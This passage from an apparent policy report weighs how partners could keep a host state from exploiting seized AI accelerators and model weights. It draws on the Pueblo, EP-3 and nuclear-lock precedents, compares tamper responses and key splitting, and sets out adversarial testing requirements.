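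The US replaced every exposed key within 15 hours except the worldwide key for the Global Positioning System (GPS), which took 11 days because it had 250,000 users and nobody had replaced it worldwide before. The investigators rated the damage from the lost cipher equipment and keys low, but the damage to tactical signals interception medium. They attributed the difference to design. The makers of cipher devices assume that an enemy will eventually get one, whereas the people responsible for interception equipment had relied on crews to protect or destroy it.

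PBS NewsHour's *American Spy Plane Recovery Complete* (2001) reported in July that the dismantled aircraft had left Hainan. Inspectors removed more than 500 pieces of equipment and checked roughly 300 for tampering. Some tampering was obvious, such as a unit put back upside down, but on some circuit boards and chips it was visible only under a microscope. The inspectors found no listening devices but could not rule them out. Partners who recovered a seized building would face the same doubt about its accelerators.

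### Permissive action links

Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for US weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Many of those weapons were on allied bases, where the host country's troops could have overpowered the few Americans guarding them. That makes the locks the closest precedent for the three-party data centre.

Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists several generations of the lock. The first used a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. Later ones used six digits, which allow a million, and stopped accepting codes after a limited number of attempts. A captor who could try one code every ten seconds without limit could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. With only ten attempts, the captor would have a 0.1% chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 0.001% chance of guessing a six-digit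 one.

The limit on attempts does not stop someone who tries to bypass the lock, so some weapons have additional features. One lets authorised people enter a command that disables essential parts of the weapon without an explosion. Another detects an attempt to get inside and disables the weapon automatically, without an order. In an accelerator, this would be called a tamper response.

Little else about the locks is public. In the 2006 USENIX talk *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a security researcher recounted their documented history but could only speculate about how they work.

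| Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|
| The weapon needs a code before anyone can arm it | How the lock connects to the rest of the weapon |
| Later locks limit the number of attempts | How long a state laboratory would need to bypass one |
| Some weapons can disable essential parts | Which parts, and whether a captor could repair them |
| The purpose is to prevent or delay unauthorised use | How much delay the designers require |

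Some requirements are public. A US Department of Defense handbook says that if a weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. No comparable figure is public for how long a lock would delay a captor. The locks are therefore good evidence that a government will put disabling features in its most valuable equipment, but weak evidence that those features would hold out against a state.

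Such a lock passes the timing test if US forces can recover or destroy the weapon before the captor gets past the lock. The three partners could use the same kind of lock but might have no forces to send. Recovering the hardware would also help them less, because the host might already have copied the weights.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is their largest buyer.

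The report relied on anonymous sources. The South China Morning Post's reprint, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed a remote shutdown feature. On 23 May, Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that smart machines connected to the internet, including chip tools, could be shut off remotely in a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He was speaking about connected machines in general and did not work for either company. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had earlier told CNN that "Nobody can control TSMC by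 force", according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The reports also leave open how it would work. According to The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), ASML might force a shutdown through a software update during maintenance. An invader could prevent that by cutting the network and keeping ASML's engineers out, so the companies would have to act before troops reached the factory.

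Withholding maintenance looks more dependable because it requires no action. The Taipei Times reports that ASML's machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without the company's spare parts. Accelerators depend much less on their maker. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a host with 10,000 accelerators and no spare parts would lose only about 80 in the 60 days that the partners need to respond.

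### Servers seized by customs

Malaysia's seizure of 30 AI servers in October 2026 was a customs case. Customs officers seize goods to enforce trade rules, not to run somebody else's model, and the owner may get the goods back. A tamper sensor would respond the same way whether a customs inspector or a soldier opened the case. If each server held four accelerators worth $30,000 each, permanent self-disabling would destroy $3.6 million of hardware during what might be a temporary dispute. Erasing only the keys would cost far less. The partners could also agree on a way to conduct lawful inspections without opening a protected enclosure.

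No government or AI company appears to have published a plan for disabling its AI data centres abroad if the host country seized them. The reports about ASML and TSMC are the closest public example, but they concern chipmaking machines rather than chips.

### From aircraft crews to data centres

Destroying equipment by hand would work even worse in a data centre than it did on the Pueblo. If 20 people had 30 minutes to destroy 10,000 accelerators, each person would have 3.6 seconds per accelerator, including the time to reach it and get it out of its rack. The staff might also be citizens of the host country and refuse. On the EP-3, the crew electronically erased the keys on all 16 devices left aboard, even though they were in shock and poorly trained. That is a small sample. The crew also wanted the erasure to work and started it themselves, so their success doesn't show whether a sensor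 would react to an intruder in time.

Replacing keys would solve only part of the problem for seized AI hardware. The partners could stop accepting the seized machines' device keys at their other sites within hours, especially if they had replacements ready. Experience with the GPS key led the US military to recommend placing future keys near their users in advance. Stolen weights, however, are more like the software on the EP-3's laptops than its cipher keys, because replacing them doesn't make the stolen copy useless.

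Both crews lost material they did not need to carry. The partners can avoid this by removing old versions of the model, expired keys and unused backups from the building while they still have access. They also need to keep a current inventory elsewhere. The EP-3's inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some classified material only after the aircraft came back.

A captor can also question the people who know how the equipment works. NSA estimated that explanations from the Pueblo's maintenance technicians saved North Korea three to six months of analysis. If questioning the data centre's engineers saved a host even two weeks, the 21-day defeat time in the earlier example would fall to seven. The partners should therefore test the protection against attackers who have the manuals and help from someone who has maintained the machines.

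## Judging what a seized accelerator could credibly destroy

A supplier's claim that an accelerator "self-destructs" is too vague to judge. The partners need to ask exactly what it destroys, which could be the keys, the weights, the settings the chip needs to start, the chip itself or the rack around it. They can then put each of these through five tests:

1. The response finishes before the holder can stop it.
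2. It works without outside power or a network connection.
3. Nobody can undo it.
4. The owner can check in advance that it works, without using it up.
5. It removes something that the holder cannot replace.

The last test is easy to overlook. The EP-3 crew erased the keys in all 16 cipher devices, but China still had torn pieces of the paper keys.

The table assumes that a sensor has noticed the intrusion. Otherwise every row fails the first test.

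| What the response destroys | In time? | Without outside power or network? | Permanent? | Testable without loss? | Irreplaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys | Yes, in under a millisecond | Yes, on a small battery | Yes | Yes, the owner can load new ones | Yes, if nobody kept a copy |
| Weights in memory | Probably, in tens of milliseconds | Only with a powerful backup supply | Yes, after a full overwrite | Yes, the owner can reload them | Only if the host has no copy and no substitute |
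| Start-up firmware and calibration data | Yes | Yes, on a small battery | Until someone leaks or re-measures them | Yes, with a backup | Firmware no, calibration data perhaps |
| Accelerator die | Unproven in a working server | Yes, with enough stored energy | Yes, if the silicon itself breaks | Only on samples | Only while the host cannot get other chips |
| Rack equipment | Yes, for a simple shutdown | Yes | No, the host can repair it | Yes, for a simple shutdown | Mostly not |

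Device keys do best, but erasing them leaves the host with working accelerators.

Destroying rack equipment after a seizure would leave the accelerators usable. An NVL72 rack, for example, has nine switches that carry the fast links between its 72 accelerators. Destroying the switches would badly slow a large training run, but the host could still connect the accelerators over a slower network or move them to an intact rack.

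For the die, the answers depend on the method. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose that a power failure should also set the antifuses described earlier, so that cutting the power would trigger the response instead of preventing it. But they left open whether an automated process could quickly repair them. If it could, the host might restore thousands of accelerators.

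### Testing something that works only once

The owner can test key erasure on every device, every month if necessary, by erasing the keys and reloading them. Testing die destruction destroys the accelerator, so the owner can do it only on samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one in 1,000 finished devices, including tampering with them to see whether they disable themselves.

An order of 10,000 accelerators would then provide ten tests. If all ten succeeded, the partners could conclude with 95% confidence only that the response works at least 74% of the time. A production run of a million would provide 1,000 tests, and if all of them succeeded, the figure would rise to 99.7%. The partners therefore gain a lot by choosing the same design as other buyers, but a common design is also easier for the host to buy and practise on.

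Even for keys, a complete test has to start with breaking into the enclosure, which ruins it. The owner can therefore test erasure on every device, but tamper detection only on samples.

Sampling is also meant to catch devices sabotaged during production. By Aarne and Petrie's figures, if 1,000 devices were sabotaged, testing one device in every 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If only one were sabotaged, sampling would almost certainly miss it, as would the inspections described earlier.

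### Why secrets and capacity fail differently

Suppose that all 10,000 accelerators in the seized building hold the same key to the weights, and that each erases it with a probability of 99.9%. On average,

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

devices fail to erase it. The chance that none fails is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. The host needs only one of the failures, so if it keeps opening devices, it will almost certainly find the key.

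Now suppose the response disables accelerators instead, but works on only 95% of them, leaving the host with 500. This is much less reliable, but it may achieve more, because a training run like DeepSeek's V3 would take about 229 days on 500 chips, and the partners need only 60 days to respond.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. Six accelerators with 192 gigabytes each can hold it, with some room left for working data. The 500 survivors could therefore hold

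500 ÷ 6 ≈ 83

copies. The next table shows how reliable the response must be on each of the 10,000 devices for the partners to have a 95% chance of reaching their goal.

| Goal | Reliability needed per device |
|---|---|
| Too few chips to train a V3-sized model within 60 days | About 82% |
| Too few chips to hold one copy of a one-terabyte model | 99.97% |
| No device left with a shared key | 99.9995% |

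The last figure allows one failure in about 195,000 attempts, and proving it would take more than half a million tests without a failure. Reducing the number of devices that hold the key is much easier. If each device is 99.9% reliable at erasing the key, the chance that they all erase it is 90% with 100 devices and 99% with ten.

These figures all assume that the devices fail independently. If they do, a response that is 95% reliable will almost always leave between 450 and 550 of the 10,000 accelerators working. But the devices have the same design and probably the same firmware, so one flaw could block the response on all of them. If the chance of that is 5%, the average number left working is still 500, but the host ends up with either none or all 10,000.

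A key shared across devices is more likely to be fully erased if failures happen together than if they happen independently. If the erasure worked either everywhere or nowhere, and worked 99.9% of the time, the key would survive in only one seizure in 1,000. The partners shouldn't rely on this, because the host's engineers will look for a flaw common to every device.

### Giving each device part of the secret

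The partners can avoid putting the whole key on any one device by splitting it into shares, so that a chosen number of shares restore the key and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. The table compares several arrangements, again with 10,000 devices that each independently have a 99.9% probability of erasing their share.

| What each device stores | What the host needs | Chance that enough survives |
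|---|---|---|
| The whole key | One failed device | Over 99.99% |
| One of six parts, with each part on about 1,667 devices | A failed device for every part | 29% |
| Its own share, with any 20 restoring the key | 20 failed devices | 0.3% |
| Its own share, with any 30 restoring the key | 30 failed devices | About 1 in 4 million |

If every device stores the whole key and ten devices fail to erase it, the host has ten chances to recover it. Splitting the key into shares, one per device, with 30 needed to rebuild it, would prevent the host from recovering it from those ten devices alone.

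The six-part arrangement resembles a data centre in which each group of six accelerators holds a one-terabyte model. Splitting helps less here because many devices hold each part. A host with five of the six parts might also rebuild the missing weights by further training, whereas five parts of a properly split key would give it no information about the key.

Splitting a key into shares protects it only while it is in storage. To start a job, the machines have to bring 30 shares together, and the device that combines them holds the whole key until it erases it. A host that knows how to defeat the enclosure could also open 30 devices. With 20 workbenches and two days per device, that would take four days, compared with two for a single device. Splitting therefore protects well against random failures but only slightly hinders an attack that works.

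FlexHEG clusters would also have shared secrets. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key and gives that key to all intended recipients. This is efficient when one device sends the same data to many others. But an attacker who compromised one recipient could read other traffic from the same senders, or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding occasional signatures that only the real sender could produce. These would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

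### Replacing what the response destroyed

Erasing the weights achieves little if the host has another copy. As long as the two risks are unrelated,

chance of denying the weights = chance that erasure works × chance that no other copy exists

Suppose erasure works 99% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that an insider has already copied the weights or the host has found a backup. The partners then succeed 79% of the time. Improving erasure to 99.99% would add less than one percentage point, while halving the risk of another copy would add about ten. Once erasure works reasonably well, spending money on vetting staff and guarding backups may do more good than spending it on a better circuit.

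The host may also have other chips. Aarne and Petrie expect large stocks of unprotected accelerators to remain in use after protected ones appear, and they propose a census to find them. Because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre chips, they think the census could cover nearly all of them. But it could not rule out a secret government data centre.

Aarne and Petrie would probably leave gaming chips out of the rules. In April 2025, Nvidia's best gaming chips were not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a state could secretly gather enough for a large cluster. They accept that people could still use small numbers of these chips to run or adapt models. Destroying the seized accelerators might therefore stop the host from training a large model, but would probably not stop it from running one.

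The effect on the host's capacity also fades as the world builds more chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, the destroyed accelerators' share of that total would halve about every ten months.

A host that loses the weights can download another model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the benchmark scores of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

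How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, based on comparing the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index with earlier closed ones.

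If the partners' model were only as good as the best public one, erasing it would deny the host about three months' advantage in general ability, which could matter a lot in a crisis. The advantage could be much larger, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. If the partners trained their model on secret data, even an open-weight model with top scores on public benchmarks would not replace it.

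### Does possession always win?

People who work on these protections disagree about whether any enclosure can withstand tampering by a state. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wanted flexHEG chips to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries", but said it was unclear whether states could compromise the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, though they still hoped to build something better.

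The opposing view is that whoever has the machine will eventually defeat its protections. The holder can practise on identical devices and wait for better tools, while the designers cannot improve an enclosure that the holder already has. Petrie and Aarne themselves say that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. Aarne and Petrie add that physical defences are much harder to prove correct than software or chip logic. The proposal described earlier for guards and monitored cables avoids relying on trusted chips partly because of such doubts.

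This argument is strong for anything still in the machine, such as an intact die or a stored key, but much weaker for a key the device has completely erased, because better tools cannot recover information that is no longer there. The holder would have to get into the device without triggering the tamper response, and each failed attempt would erase that device's copy of the key.

The host's chance of getting the key then depends heavily on how many copies it has. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a host with 10,000 copies will almost certainly succeed, while a host with ten has a 1% chance. The host can improve its odds by practising on devices that don't hold the key, so the partners cannot treat that 1% as fixed.

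Aarne and Petrie support flexHEG but do not expect the enclosure to be enough on its own. They write that a system could do without a register of chips only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody could misuse unprotected chips. They think these conditions might eventually be met but are very unlikely to be when governments first rely on the devices, so they would add inspections and intelligence work.

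Under the timing test, an enclosure has to last only until the partners' response takes effect or, if they have no useful response, until what it protects has lost most of its value. An enclosure can pass this test even if the pessimists are right that every enclosure eventually fails. The table gives rough periods, assuming open-weight models continue to lag by about as much as they do now.

| What the enclosure protects | How long it must hold |
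|---|---|
| Weights of a leading public model | About 3–4 months from the model's release |
| Weights of a leading public model for cybersecurity | About 6–7 months from its release |
| An accelerator's capacity for frontier development | Up to 3.9 years after its successor appears |
| Personal data or military secrets in the weights | Possibly decades |

An enclosure that held for six months would thus be good enough for a general-purpose public model, even if a state could always open it after that. The same enclosure would be a poor way to deny the state computing capacity, unless each additional device also took a long time to open. But nobody appears to have published measurements of how long it takes to defeat an enclosure around an AI accelerator, so the partners cannot yet tell whether one would hold for months or only days.

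### What hostile experts would have to show

The partners need to find out by paying skilled people to attack the protection. Gekker and colleagues warn that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states, and that organisations often give their testers too little money or forbid the most realistic attacks. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market. The warning is still reasonable given the difference in scale. Twenty experts working for six months put in ten person-years, which the 1,000 experts assumed in the SL5 standard would match in less than four days.

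Testers can make up for some of this with a head start. Gekker and colleagues would give them insider credentials, access to the building and full knowledge of the system. For seized hardware, the partners should add practice devices and help from a maintenance engineer. They could also let one team start with the outer enclosure open, to measure how much delay the inner one provides.

This matters especially if the host helped build the protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make one of several nested enclosures, so that each bloc can trust at least its own. After a seizure, the host would already know how to open the layer it made, so the partners should not count on that layer for any delay.

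A test report should answer at least these questions:

- How long did the first success take, and what did it cost?
- How long did each further device take?
- How many devices did the testers ruin on the way?
- Did the response finish every time, including after the testers cut the power and the network?
- Could a separate team recover anything from the devices that had responded, or get them working again?

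Gekker and colleagues also want testers to report weaknesses they found but could not exploit. A state with more time might exploit one. They suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws, followed by a new test. Such deadlines are practical for software, but the owner may have to replace a sealed enclosure to fix it. The partners should therefore finish the main tests before they install 10,000 devices.

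It also matters who does the testing. Aarne and Petrie propose giving outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and rewarding intelligence agencies that compromise the production process. Random selection prevents a supplier from submitting specially made samples. The partners could also ask their own agencies to attack the enclosures, although an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret for its own use. Inviting the host's experts would help the host trust the device, but it would also let those experts practice for a real attack.

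A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a device is secure. If ten devices hold the key and the partners want at most a 5% chance of losing it, each attack must have no more than about a 0.5% chance of success. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take nearly 600 failed attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods the testers tried, and a new method could raise the chance of success from almost zero to almost one.

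Partners who need 60 days to respond might set a target of 180, to allow for a state's greater resources. To pass, the device would have to keep a test key from several separate teams for 180 days, even though each team had full documentation and practice devices. Every device the teams opened would also have to erase the key. If one team extracted it in 30 days, the partners would have to assume that the host could do so at least as fast. They would need to respond in less than 30 days or keep the key out of the building.
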